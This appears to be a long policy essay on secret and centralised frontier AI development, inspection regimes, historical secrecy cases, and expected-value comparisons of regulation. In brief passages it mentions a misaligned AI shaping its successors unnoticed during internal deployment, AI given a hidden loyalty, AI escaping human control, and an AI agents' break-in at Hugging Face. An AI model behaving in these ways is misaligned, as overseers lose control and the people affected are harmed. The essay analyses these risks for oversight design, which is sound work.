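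Inspections can make a secret project more reckless by giving its leaders a reason to hurry. A project that takes a year has a 33% chance of escaping detection by the five methods above. If its leaders could finish in six months by skipping safety work, that chance would rise to 57%. Assuming that discovery and disaster are equally bad for them, they would gain by skipping the work as long as this added less than 43 percentage points to the risk of disaster. Better detection deters some projects, but it gives those that go ahead more reason to skip safety work.

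On the other hand, leaders who fear discovery may keep their model off the internet and let very few people use it, which would also make accidents like the one at Hugging Face less likely. They would also face no pressure from customers or a release date. A covert project still seems likely to be the more dangerous of the two, particularly if its model is hard to control. This is a judgement about incentives, and there is no known covert frontier project to check it against.

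### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972. The convention, which took effect in 1975, banned developing and stockpiling biological weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet government then expanded its weapons programme, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation that posed as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later estimated that about 60,000 people had worked in the whole programme at its height.

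In April 1979, anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth, but Western governments learned how large the Soviet biological weapons programme was only when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted that it existed in 1992.

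The programme met most of the first condition for harm, since it produced weapons on a large scale and stayed largely hidden for 14 years after the ban took effect. With a 20% chance of being uncovered by foreign governments each year, it would have had only a 4% chance of staying hidden that long. The real yearly chance was probably much lower, although people remember this case because detection failed. Sverdlovsk also supports the fear that secret work is less safe, because officials hiding a weapons plant could not tell doctors what had made their patients ill.

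But the case doesn't show that the convention made things worse. The Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme before 1972 and might have expanded it without the convention. The United States had given up its own biological weapons in 1969, before the convention existed. The case shows more clearly that a ban without inspections gives other countries very little information about who is obeying it.

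### Iraq before and after 1991

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor near Baghdad. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the attack forced Iraq onto a slower and more difficult route to a bomb, but also led it to start a covert weapons programme. Ten years later, despite the programme's great inefficiency, Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

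Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected, said that the programme grew from 400 people and $400 million to 7,000 people and $10 billion after the attack. Some of his later claims about Iraqi weapons were wrong, so these numbers may be unreliable. Defenders of the strike reply that Saddam Hussein already wanted a bomb in 1981 and that the reactor would have helped him get it. Whether the strike made things worse depends on what Iraq would have done without it. The case is relevant to governments that plan to enforce an AI ban by force, because an attack that destroys a building can also make a country more determined to replace it somewhere less visible.

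Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) visited Iraq regularly throughout the 1980s. They mostly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared and missed the secret work. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) calls this focus on declared sites the best-known weakness of the older safeguards.

Inspection worked much better after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. The UN Security Council gave inspectors the power to go almost anywhere, and they uncovered the enrichment programme and dismantled what remained of it. American-led investigators who searched the country after the 2003 invasion concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991 and had not restarted it. The American government had justified the invasion partly by claiming that Iraq was rebuilding the programme, so false alarms can also do great harm.

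Other strong inspection systems also have a good record. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* finds no known major failure in the strictest widely used systems, which detected the few known attempts at serious violations. However, a violation that nobody detected would not appear in that record. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) has the same problem when it counts four clandestine nuclear efforts that came to light after 1991, in Iraq, Iran, Syria and North Korea. Its estimate that inspectors detect such efforts about 90% of the time can't be checked against that list.

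Detecting a project doesn't always stop it either. In 1992, North Korea told the IAEA that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times. Other governments had years of warning, and North Korea still tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

Nuclear work leaves physical traces, such as radioactive particles that inspectors can wipe off a wall. A finished training run leaves nothing comparable outside the data centre, and its product is a file that people can copy. The amount of material needed for a bomb stays roughly constant, while the computation needed for a given AI capability keeps falling.

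The most important difference may be how much ordinary equipment could serve a banned purpose. Under MIRI's draft agreement, companies would keep large data centres running for permitted uses. A government that decided to break the agreement openly could switch them to banned training within days, so even if inspectors saw the violation at once, they might have too little time to respond. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and say that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments instead dismantled the chips and their supply chain. They chose the milder rule to preserve the benefits of existing AI.

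Some differences favour AI inspectors. Nobody can yet make frontier chips in a hidden workshop, and a large cluster uses a lot of electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that 100,000 H100s use about 130 megawatts. The incentive to cheat may also be weaker. A government that builds a secret bomb expects to control it, whereas one that signed a ban because it feared losing control of superintelligence would be taking that risk by cheating. This argument holds only while the government believes the danger is real. Leaders who think their own scientists could manage it would still be tempted to cheat.

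### A race in which ignorance helps

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) presents a model that seems to make secrecy less alarming. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a skill level drawn at random between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest skill minus safety wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. The higher *μ* is, the more skill matters relative to cutting corners.

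The table gives the risk of disaster when there are two teams and each thinks a safe victory by its rival is as bad as a disaster.

| What the teams know | Risk if *μ* = 1 | Risk if *μ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither team's skill | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own skill | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' skill | 67% | 42% |

In the bottom row, a leader that knows the size of its lead sets its safety level equal to that lead, because any more would let the rival win. With *μ* = 1, the average gap between two random skill levels is one third, so the leader's average safety is also one third and the risk is 67%. If neither team knows its own skill, each chooses a safety level of one half. At that level, cutting safety by one percentage point raises a team's chance of winning by about one point but lowers the chance that its victory is safe by one point, and the two effects cancel out.

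A project that a ban drives into secrecy still knows its own skill, so the effect of secrecy is the difference between the second and third rows. Secrecy lowers the risk by about 9 percentage points in the second case and not at all in the first. Most of the benefit of ignorance comes from teams not knowing their own skill, which a treaty can't bring about.

The number of teams matters more than whether they know each other's skill. With *μ* = 1, the risk is 83% with five teams and 67% with two, whether or not they have that knowledge. If a ban reduces five open developers to two secret ones, all of the drop in risk comes from having fewer developers.

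Another assumption in the model is that a secret team can reach any safety level as easily as an open one. If losing outside testers made a secret team's system even 10 percentage points more likely to fail, that would outweigh the benefit of secrecy in both columns. A further assumption is that teams correctly judge the chances of a rival they can't see. In the late 1950s, many American officials believed that the Soviet Union was ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States built up its own force partly in response. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that the Soviet lead did not exist. Governments that can't see a rival's AI work could also overestimate it, in which case knowing more would slow the race.

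In the model, however, two teams that know they are exactly level have no lead to give up for safety, so the risk of disaster reaches 100%. If a treaty held the United States and China to the same verified limit and then suddenly collapsed, it would leave them in roughly that position. A follow-up to *Plan A* records a related objection from the researcher Tom Davidson. He describes the computing power that such an agreement keeps out of AI research as "dry tinder", because governments could quickly redirect it if the agreement broke down.

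## Secret programmes run by governments

A government can develop frontier AI in secret without breaking a treaty, if its own laws allow it. The government may begin with a rule to keep spies out of private laboratories and end with a single, classified frontier programme under state control. With each step, fewer people can notice a mistake.

In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at almost any intellectual task. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have officials consider nationalisation among other options.

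### From security rules to a single project

Security rules are the easiest step to justify. A thief who copies a model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work) gets the whole model, so a government might demand background checks, isolated networks and limits on foreign staff. It can make these measures a condition of help that companies want. The think tank IFP (2025) proposed using loans under the Defense Production Act to speed up permits for data centres in return for stronger security.

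Next, officials decide who may use a model or know how it works. The Commerce Department's June 2026 directive did this to two of Anthropic's models for 18 days. The Atomic Energy Act goes much further, and no American statute treats AI research the same way. Since 1946 the Act has treated information about nuclear weapons and the production of their fuel as "restricted data", which is secret from the moment anybody creates it, even a private person who has never seen a government document. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and dropped the case only after similar material appeared elsewhere.

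The 1946 Act is also the closest precedent for a state monopoly. It gave the government ownership of nearly all plants that could produce bomb material, exempting research facilities too small to supply a bomb. In 1954 Congress let private companies build nuclear reactors, so a state can give up such a monopoly.

A president might reach a similar result without a new law. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, explains that the Defense Production Act lets the executive compel companies to accept defence contracts and control the distribution of scarce materials. By sending the necessary chips to one project, officials could in effect prevent anyone else from training a frontier model without nationalising any company. She adds that it is disputed whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In 1952 the Supreme Court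 stopped President Truman from seizing steel mills during the Korean War because no statute authorised it. Security conditions and priority contracts therefore have a firm legal basis, but a full state monopoly on frontier AI would probably need an Act of Congress.

None of these steps makes the next inevitable. American arms manufacturers have worked under strict security rules for decades and are still private companies. But a laboratory whose staff need clearances and whose customers need official approval has less to lose by joining a government project.

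### What changes when laboratories merge

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson, compares having one Western project with having several. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how societies should prepare for very advanced AI.

A merger would remove the pressure on Western companies to cut corners in order to beat one another. The benefit may be small, because teams inside the project could still race and regulation could slow separate companies too. A merger would also end some good effects of competition. Rivals examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell which ones are safer.

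The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. A project that pooled all Western chips would progress faster, which might give it a long enough lead to pause at the most dangerous moment. But China might merge its own developers in response or try to slow the project down, for example by blockading Taiwan. Bureaucracy and a narrower range of ideas could also slow the project. And if leaders had justified the project as a way to beat China, they would find it politically harder to pause, however large their lead.

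Suppose four equal American developers merge and can train with four times as much computation. If effective computation grows 7.5-fold a year, as in the earlier example of a halt, the merger gains them about eight months of progress. If three equal Chinese developers then merge, they gain about six and a half months, and the American lead grows by less than two months. If bureaucracy slowed the American project by a tenth, it would lose that gain within a year and a half.

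A single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more money to spend on each. It would also be a more tempting target, so attacks might come earlier and be more serious. Hadshar and Davidson think that a merger would probably make weights harder to steal, but that China would also try harder to steal them. The merger might therefore protect weights better from criminals and small states than from China.

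Concentration of power was the deciding factor in their verdict. Competing projects have the expertise and the incentive to expose each other's misconduct. They also have to sell good models to survive, which spreads the technology. A single project could hoard its best models, and its leaders would work closely with one president. Somebody inside might give the AI a secret loyalty to one person, and few outsiders could detect it. The project's founders could require it to sell access and accept oversight, but later leaders could reverse these policies.

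Hadshar and Davidson's best guess is that centralising would probably do more harm than good, but they are far more confident that the answer is unclear. They say that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. They think that whether we get a good or a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects.

Hadshar and Davidson's guess depends heavily on how likely they think AI is to escape human control. They put the risk of disaster from misaligned AI below 10%. Even if a merger halved that risk, the gain would be less than 5 percentage points, and an equal rise in the risk of permanent dictatorship would cancel it (assuming the two are equally bad). Someone who put the initial risk at 50% could accept a rise of up to 25 points. Hadshar and Davidson did not model this trade-off, and they list it among the ways they could be wrong. They say they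 could also be wrong if only a single project can be made secure, or if regulation fails to restrain competing laboratories.

### The security case for a national project

The central claim of *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) is that the United States has no lead to protect if spies can copy everything its laboratories produce. Harris and Harris spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists, including intelligence officers, former special forces operators and laboratory staff. They believe China has almost certainly penetrated every leading American laboratory. Many of their interviewees thought China might wait until an American company was close to superintelligence, then copy its work, sabotage its data centre and finish developing the technology at home.

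The data centres were poorly protected. A former special forces operator who visited one estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component, and the site's head of security said repairs would take at least six months. One Taiwanese company makes 70% of the small chips that monitor servers even when the servers are switched off, and a spy who controlled those chips could get into the servers. Several teams have looked into upgrading existing data centres to resist a hostile state and have tentatively concluded that it can't be done. Harris and Harris therefore want new sites, away from cities, with security built in from the start.

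Outsiders can't check much of this evidence, because most of the interviewees are anonymous and long passages are blacked out. The published cases of theft, such as a former Google engineer who took AI secrets to Chinese firms, show that theft does happen but not that every laboratory is compromised. But Hadshar and Davidson concede that they are not security experts, and the people who have attacked such sites professionally deserve more weight on this question.

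Good security may not require a merger. The attack that would cost $20,000 has a fix that costs a few hundred thousand dollars, and a regulator could require it. Harris and Harris themselves say that many of their recommendations make sense without a national project. The case for merging is stronger for the expensive measures. If every developer needs a new site, a supply chain free of Chinese parts and its own counterintelligence staff, five developers must each pay for all three and compete for the same few experts.

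Harris and Harris are also less enthusiastic about state control than their title suggests. Most of the specialists they asked, including some in government, doubted that officials could run such a project day to day. Technology companies were expected to spend $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget, so private investors would have to pay for much of the project. Harris and Harris would limit the government to overall supervision and close monitoring of security, control of the AI and the chain of command.

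Harris and Harris expect the secret government project to be noticed because it would use so much electricity. China could therefore respond from the first day, even if the work itself stayed secret. Harris and Harris also want the project to disrupt Chinese AI programmes from the beginning. They accept that this could lead to escalation, but argue that private development of superintelligence would provoke retaliation too.

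### A project run by several governments

Forethought has since published arguments for state involvement. Its *AGI and World Government* (2026) considers the possibility that AI could rapidly improve itself into superintelligence, and that the first project to get there might gain such an advantage over everyone else that it became, in effect, a world government. If so, it matters a great deal who runs the project. Company boards exist to oversee businesses, and a chief executive might outwit or ignore one, whereas democratic governments have at least had practice in restraining political power. If a private project came close to such an advantage, its government would probably take it over anyway, in haste and without allies.

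The same reasoning favours several governments over one, because if one government became authoritarian, the others could resist. Forethought says only that these reasons matter more if a world government is a real possibility, and that other considerations could outweigh them. They are compatible with the 2024 verdict, because Hadshar and Davidson thought governments could prevent a leading project from gaining such a large advantage, for instance by making it sell cheap access to nearly its best models.

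Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) gives a detailed design, based on Intelsat, the organisation that several governments set up in the 1960s to run communications satellites. The founders would be the United States and eight allies:

- The United States would hold 52% of the equity and the other founders 15% between them. Votes would follow equity.
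- Ordinary decisions would need a simple majority. Major ones, such as what values the AI should follow, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.
- Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centres.
- Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, and nobody could decrypt them unless two thirds of the founders agreed.

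Under the voting rule in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, the United States could hold a two-thirds majority by itself. Companies may buy up to 23% of the equity but get no votes. If they bought the full 23%, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5% of the votes. It would still need five other founders to agree to a major decision, but the paper's draft treaty omits this condition. The shutdown switches and divided weights are therefore more important safeguards than the voting rule, though the paper acknowledges in a footnote that the United States might plausibly refuse the switches.

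The author tentatively considers such a project the best feasible option, but has become more hesitant since first writing the proposal. He now thinks it more likely that AI's self-improvement will be fairly modest and that ordinary commercial incentives will be enough to keep AI under control. Both changes weaken the case for any centralised project.

### Who can no longer check the work

Classification shuts out most of the outsiders who might catch a developer's mistakes, and a programme can replace only some of them.

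| Outside check | What classification takes away | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists | They can't test the model or repeat an experiment | Reviewers with security clearances |
| Courts | Officials can withhold evidence as a state secret | Judges who examine the evidence in private |
| Press | Sources risk prison, and requests for records fail | Public summaries by an inspector general |
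| Legislators | Only a few learn the details | A cleared committee with its own technical staff |
| Rivals | Nobody else has a comparable model | Competing teams inside the programme |

The substitutes work best for technical mistakes. An engineer with a clearance can find a flaw in a test environment as well as an independent engineer can, though managers have to listen if it is to be fixed. The substitutes work less well for judging whether the programme should continue, because everyone with a clearance can lose it and many depend on the programme for their careers. During the Manhattan Project, only a few leaders in Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman, who had chaired the Senate's committee on war spending, got a full briefing only after he became president.

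Courts tend to trust officials who claim secrecy. In 1953 the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold its report on a bomber crash from the widows of three civilians who had died, without requiring a judge to read it first. When the report became public decades later, it contained little about secret equipment, but it showed that the plane lacked heat shields the Air Force had ordered installed on the engines. A judge who read the report in private might have noticed this.

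### The human radiation experiments

Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the Manhattan Project and its successor injected 18 people with plutonium to learn how the body handles it. The first, Ebb Cade, was a construction worker hospitalised after a car accident. In December 1949, the Hanford plutonium plant in Washington state deliberately released radioactive iodine to test methods for detecting Soviet plants. Residents found out about the release, now known as the Green Run, only in 1986.

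President Bill Clinton appointed an advisory committee in 1994 to investigate such cases, and it published its report in October 1995. The committee found that officials sometimes had genuine national security reasons for keeping the information secret, but that they also worried about embarrassment and lawsuits. In April 1947 the Atomic Energy Commission instructed staff to classify documents about human experiments that might harm public opinion or lead to legal claims.

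Secrecy also weakened the rules meant to protect research subjects. In 1953 Defense Secretary Charles Wilson issued a memorandum requiring researchers to obtain their subjects' consent. The memorandum was secret, so subjects could not know about this protection or demand it.

The Department of Energy's *Human Radiation Experiments* reports that research on people was typically unclassified after about 1950, but some important information stayed hidden. An AI programme could likewise declassify most of its work without disclosing its accidents.

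After seeing the files, the committee judged that the physical harm from radiation was probably less than the damage done by the initial secrecy and later dishonesty (quoted in FYI's *Panel Releases Report on Human Radiation Experiments*, 1995). Communities had lost trust in the government, and patients' families had spent decades without an explanation. The judgement can hardly be true of every group the committee studied, since several hundred uranium miners died of lung cancer.

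Correction came from outside the government and took nearly 50 years. A newsletter reported on the plutonium injections in 1976, and *Mother Jones* magazine wrote about radiation experiments in 1981, after its reporter obtained hundreds of documents under the Freedom of Information Act. The scandal forced the government to act only after *The Albuquerque Tribune* identified some of the victims in 1993. According to the Department of Energy's record of the official response, the Clinton administration changed rules that had kept documents secret for years longer than necessary. Earlier declassification helps historians, but it would come far too late to correct a three-year frontier AI project.

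Openness doesn't guarantee correction either, because outsiders have to care about what they can see. In the Tuskegee study, which began in 1932, American government doctors observed about 400 Black men with syphilis without treating them. The doctors published their findings in medical journals, yet the study continued until 1972, when a newspaper report caused a public outcry. The radiation cases do support a narrower fear that officials with the power to classify information will also use it to protect themselves. The committee was not sure that environmental laws passed since 1949 would prevent another Green Run, because secrecy can undermine the public reviews those laws require.

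### Secrecy inside private laboratories

Frontier AI development is already partly secret without a government programme. Companies use their newest models internally for months before release, and some models never reach the public. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, involved an unreleased model. Harris and Harris report that some laboratories filter what they tell the government through their policy teams and forbid researchers to speak to officials directly.

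Researchers began to treat this as a separate problem in 2025. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, which Hastings-Woodhouse cites, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues described two main dangers of internal deployment, a company's use of a model for its own work. A misaligned AI doing the company's research could shape its successors without anybody noticing. Or the company could gain great power through AI that nobody outside knew about. The paper found almost no rules for internal deployment and recommended, among other things, that safety policies cover it and that governments receive some information about it.

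The law now partly covers companies' internal use of their models. California's SB 53 requires large developers to address the risks of internal use in their safety frameworks. They must also send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are confidential, so outside scientists can't see them. The voluntary White House accord also covers models during training, but a company can still use a powerful model internally without anyone's permission.

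A company's secrets are easier to expose than a government's. Courts can order a company to hand over documents, and the company can't refuse by claiming they are state secrets, as a government can. An employee who reveals a danger risks being fired or sued, while someone who reveals classified information risks prison. Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR had all published accounts of the July break-in by the end of August. If the break-in had come from a classified programme, Hugging Face could still have announced it, but officials could have refused to say who was responsible, and METR would have needed security clearances to see the records.

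Governments also have some advantages over companies. Voters can remove their leaders, inspectors general have a legal right to see agency records, and the people running a state project don't have to please investors. A government that replaced five secretive companies with one well-supervised project might let more independent people see the work. The loss of outside scrutiny is greatest if companies would otherwise have faced stronger disclosure laws, because classification would prevent that additional disclosure too.

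### Safeguards for a classified project

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the United States should centralise AI development, but warns that a careless project could do more damage than the status quo. She draws on interviews with experts to propose seven safety features.

The first is fast, protected reporting. Technical staff would report every quarter, whenever effective computation grew by a set factor, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. At 7.5-fold growth a year, effective computation doubles about every four months, so the growth-based reports would add little to the quarterly ones unless progress accelerated. Urgent warnings could travel through something like CRITIC, the American system for intelligence alerts. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time for critical intelligence to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one. Employees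 who disagreed with their managers could take the dispute to an expert panel through a representative, so that they could stay anonymous.

Any member of the technical staff could also stop a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line. Longer pauses would need approval from increasingly senior people. This safeguard would cost little, but a spy could misuse it, and staff might hesitate to stop a run that cost a billion dollars.

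The strongest proposal is a civilian board of technical experts with legal power to block a project's next step. Before training a model, using it internally or giving it new permissions, the developers would have to make a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the step is safe. They could continue only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse cites as a precedent the board that oversees America's nuclear weapons plants, whose members need recognised expertise and Senate approval. That board can only make recommendations, so an AI board would need more power than it has.

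Separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks. An independent intelligence division would track foreign rivals, because developers who want to move faster have a reason to exaggerate a rival's progress. Some Manhattan Project scientists later thought that mistaken beliefs about German and Soviet progress had made their project less cautious. Another group, outside the secret core, would develop ways to verify treaties, so that leaders could choose an agreement instead of a race. Finally, the project would have a plan for AI that does AI research, with a hard limit on how much that AI may speed up the work. If research went 30 times faster, human reviewers might need 30 times as many hours to keep up.

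These measures would restore much of the technical scrutiny that classification removes, but they seem less likely to restrain the project's own leaders. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but declined to reinstate those who had sued. A president who wanted faster progress could put similar pressure on an AI board, and the public might not learn why its members had left. Hadshar and Davidson say they have seen no plan nearly strong enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks.

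The safeguards also conflict with the usual reason for starting such a project, which is to beat China. Hastings-Woodhouse acknowledges that nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so a project that followed her rules would have to pause until researchers could. Leaders who had promised to win would be tempted to weaken the rules instead. A single national project could at least pause without losing to a domestic competitor, which no private laboratory can do today.

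A narrower project would keep more of the outside checks. Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central body that only trains the basic models and tests their safety. It would have to share models nearly as capable as its best with several private companies, which would adapt and sell them. Independent scientists and customers could then find flaws in a model similar to the secret one, although they still could not examine the most capable version.

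## How to compare a regulation with the default

A classified government programme is exempt from most outside checks, but that counts against it only if outsiders would learn more about private laboratories. Every other failure of regulation needs to be compared with the default in the same way, but people on both sides of the debate often compare something real with something ideal.

### Ideal governments and ideal markets

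In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that private companies invest too little in research, because it is risky and others can copy the results. He saw this as a reason for governments to pay for more of it. Demsetz (1969), in *Information and Efficiency*, replied that Arrow had compared real markets with a perfect arrangement instead of a real government. He called this the "nirvana approach", and Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) quotes his list of three fallacies that come with it. In AI policy they might look like this:

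- The grass is always greener: a company failed to contain its agents, so a government agency would have done better.
- The free lunch: compulsory tests would make models safer, and nobody asks what other work the testers would give up.
- The people could be different: officials would resist the pressures that make executives careless.

Critics of regulation make the opposite mistake when they compare a slow, captured agency with companies that stay careful because they fear losing customers or being sued. Those pressures did not keep OpenAI's agents out of Hugging Face. In *Varieties of Comparative Institutional Analysis*, Cole (2013) argues that Demsetz himself took the nirvana approach in his 1967 paper on private property, where he claimed to compare several institutions but analysed only one.

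A comparison should apply the same questions to both the regulation and the default. Someone who doubts that a licensing office could hire enough AI experts should also ask how many the courts have, since more disputes would go to court without the office.

### Three baselines

The easiest baseline to measure is the present, with conditions held fixed. A second, the projected default, adds the changes that analysts expect without the proposal, such as new state laws or better security at the laboratories. A third assumes that a legislature hurriedly passes a harsh law after a serious accident.

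Whether a regulation appears to help can depend on whether it is compared with today's risk or with the projected default. Suppose Congress considers a federal law that requires modest audits and overrides all state AI laws, and "risk" means the chance of a catastrophe over the next ten years. The projected default is lower than today's risk because several states would soon require stricter audits. The federal law could therefore reduce risk from today's level but still leave it higher than the default. A second, rushed law raises the risk because it bans large training runs so abruptly that some developers continue in secret.

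| Baseline | Risk without the federal law | Risk with it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present conditions held fixed | 10% | 8.5% | Passes by 1.5 points |
| Projected default, no accident | 8% | 8.5% | Fails by 0.5 points |
| Rushed law after an accident | 11% | 8.5% | Passes by 2.5 points |

The present is the wrong baseline here, because the state audits would have come anyway. The other two baselines are both possible futures, so a forecast of the default should weight each by its probability. If the federal law would prevent a rushed law, it beats the default once the chance of a rushed law exceeds about 17%. If it would prevent only half of such laws, that chance has to exceed 29%, and if it would prevent none, the federal law never beats the default.

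Rushed regulation is not always harmful. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. Regulators then introduced new curbs that pause trading when prices move too fast. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) cites these curbs as good regulation of a new danger. A first draft can also be worse than the law that follows. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill that would have made it a crime to put any description of bomb-making online. The version that eventually passed covered only people who knowingly helped a crime, according to Narayanan and Kapoor's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026).

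Anyone who uses the third baseline should therefore say how bad the rushed law would be and why the proposal would make it less likely, since almost any bill looks good compared with a bad enough hypothetical one.

### The expected-value formula

Let *p* be the chance that a rule works and *R* the risk it then removes. Let *q* be the chance that it backfires and *A* the risk it then adds. *K* is what the rule costs in money and delayed benefits, converted into the same units. Then

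Expected benefit = *pR* − *qA* − *K*.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a rule has a 50% chance of cutting catastrophic risk by 3 percentage points, a 20% chance of raising it by 5, and a 30% chance of having no effect. The expected cut is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 points and the expected rise is 0.2 × 5 = 1 point, so the rule lowers expected risk by a net 0.5 points, before counting its costs.

The break-even probability is the chance of backfiring at which the expected harm equals the expected benefit. If the chance of no effect stays at 30%, each extra point of *q* comes out of *p*, so *p* = 0.7 − *q*. Setting 3(0.7 − *q*) equal to 5*q* gives *q* = 2.1/8, or about 26%. More generally, if *n* is the chance of no effect,

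break-even *q* = (*R*(1 − *n*) − *K*) / (*R* + *A*).

To include costs in the comparison, an analyst has to put a dollar value on a catastrophe. American agencies have recently valued each death prevented at about $13 million. On that basis, a catastrophe that killed a million people would be a loss of $13 trillion, and reducing its probability by one percentage point would be worth $130 billion. A rule that cost $26 billion would then have to reduce the probability by 0.2 percentage points to break even.

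| Assumptions | Break-even chance of backfiring |
|---|---|
| The original example | 26% |
| The rule also costs $26 billion | 24% |
| Backfiring adds 3 points instead of 5 | 35% |
| Backfiring adds 10 points | 16% |
| The chance of no effect is 60% instead of 30% | 15% |

The $26 billion cost changes the result by only about two percentage points. The result depends far more on how often and how badly the rule backfires, although public debate about AI bills tends to be about compliance costs.

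Two mistakes are easy to make with the formula. The first is to count only the change in risk at the companies a rule covers. *R* and *A* refer to risk to everyone, so a rule can work as intended at those companies and still backfire. If a rule removes 3 points of risk at home and adds 2 abroad, it has removed 1 point, and an analyst who enters 3 will overstate the benefit threefold. The second mistake is to estimate the chances without comparing the rule to the default. If a rule requires audits that companies would do anyway, most of the probability belongs under "no effect."

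### Waiting, trying and repealing

In the example so far, a government adopts the rule permanently or not at all. Now suppose that in a year everyone will know whether the rule works. The government could wait until then to decide, or adopt the rule now and repeal it if it backfires. The better choice depends on how much of the rule's effect would come in the first year.

| Choice | Points of risk removed if a tenth of the effect comes in year one | If half of it does |
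|---|---|---|
| Adopt permanently now | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Wait a year, adopt only if it would work | 1.35 | 0.75 |
| Adopt now, repeal after a year if it backfires | 1.4 | 1.0 |

Waiting is better than permanent adoption unless more than two thirds of the effect would come in the first year. Adopting a repealable rule is better than both, because it removes some risk in the meantime.

The second row also assumes that a government can learn whether the rule works without trying it. This is sometimes possible, because other countries or states may try the rule first, and researchers may find out whether a threshold corresponds to danger. But nobody will learn how developers respond to a reporting duty until one exists somewhere, so a government gains nothing by waiting for that evidence.

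Repeal is harder in practice than in the table. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 2001 and set 16 of its surveillance provisions to expire at the end of 2005. In 2006 it made 14 of them permanent. Even a complete repeal may not undo the damage, because researchers who moved abroad may stay there and a secret project may continue. The third row therefore fits a reporting duty fairly well but fits a state monopoly very badly.

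The default can be irreversible too. A developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall the copies, so a government that waits a year can no longer prevent that release.

### Acting needlessly and failing to act

Regulators can err by restricting something harmless or by leaving something dangerous alone. Suppose acting needlessly does 1 unit of harm and failing to act against a real danger does 20. If a rule always works, it is worth adopting when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. This is the usual argument for precaution, and it is correct but incomplete.

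The threshold changes a great deal once the rule can fail. It rises to about 9% if the rule has a 50% chance of working, and to about 23% if the rule also has the earlier example's 20% chance of backfiring, with harm in the same proportion of 5 to 3. People who want to act on a small probability of disaster therefore need a rule that is very unlikely to make the disaster worse.

CSIS's *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation* (2023) describes the harm from the wrong regulation as benefits that society gives up before it has fully appreciated them. That covers delayed medicines and lost productivity gains, but it leaves out added danger, which is the larger part of the harm in most of the ways an AI rule can fail.

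### What official impact analysis asks for

American agencies already have to make this kind of comparison before they issue a major rule. Executive Order 12866, signed by President Clinton in 1993, tells them to identify the problem, including failures of "private markets or public institutions", and to assess the alternatives, including not regulating. Circular A-4, from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), explains how. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in November 2023. OMB withdrew the replacement in February 2025 and restored the old one, according to *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* by Dudley (2025), who once ran the office that reviews federal rules. *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes, 2026) still favours an update, with some caveats.

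Under the 2003 Circular, an agency should project a baseline of how the world would probably look without the rule, allowing for changes in markets and in other regulations. If several baselines are reasonable and the choice matters, the agency should consider using more than one. When a rule carries out a statute, the agency can compare it with the world before the statute or after it (Hay and Xie 2023, *Circular A-4*). Comparing it with the world after the statute makes the rule look cheaper, because this attributes most of the burden to Congress.

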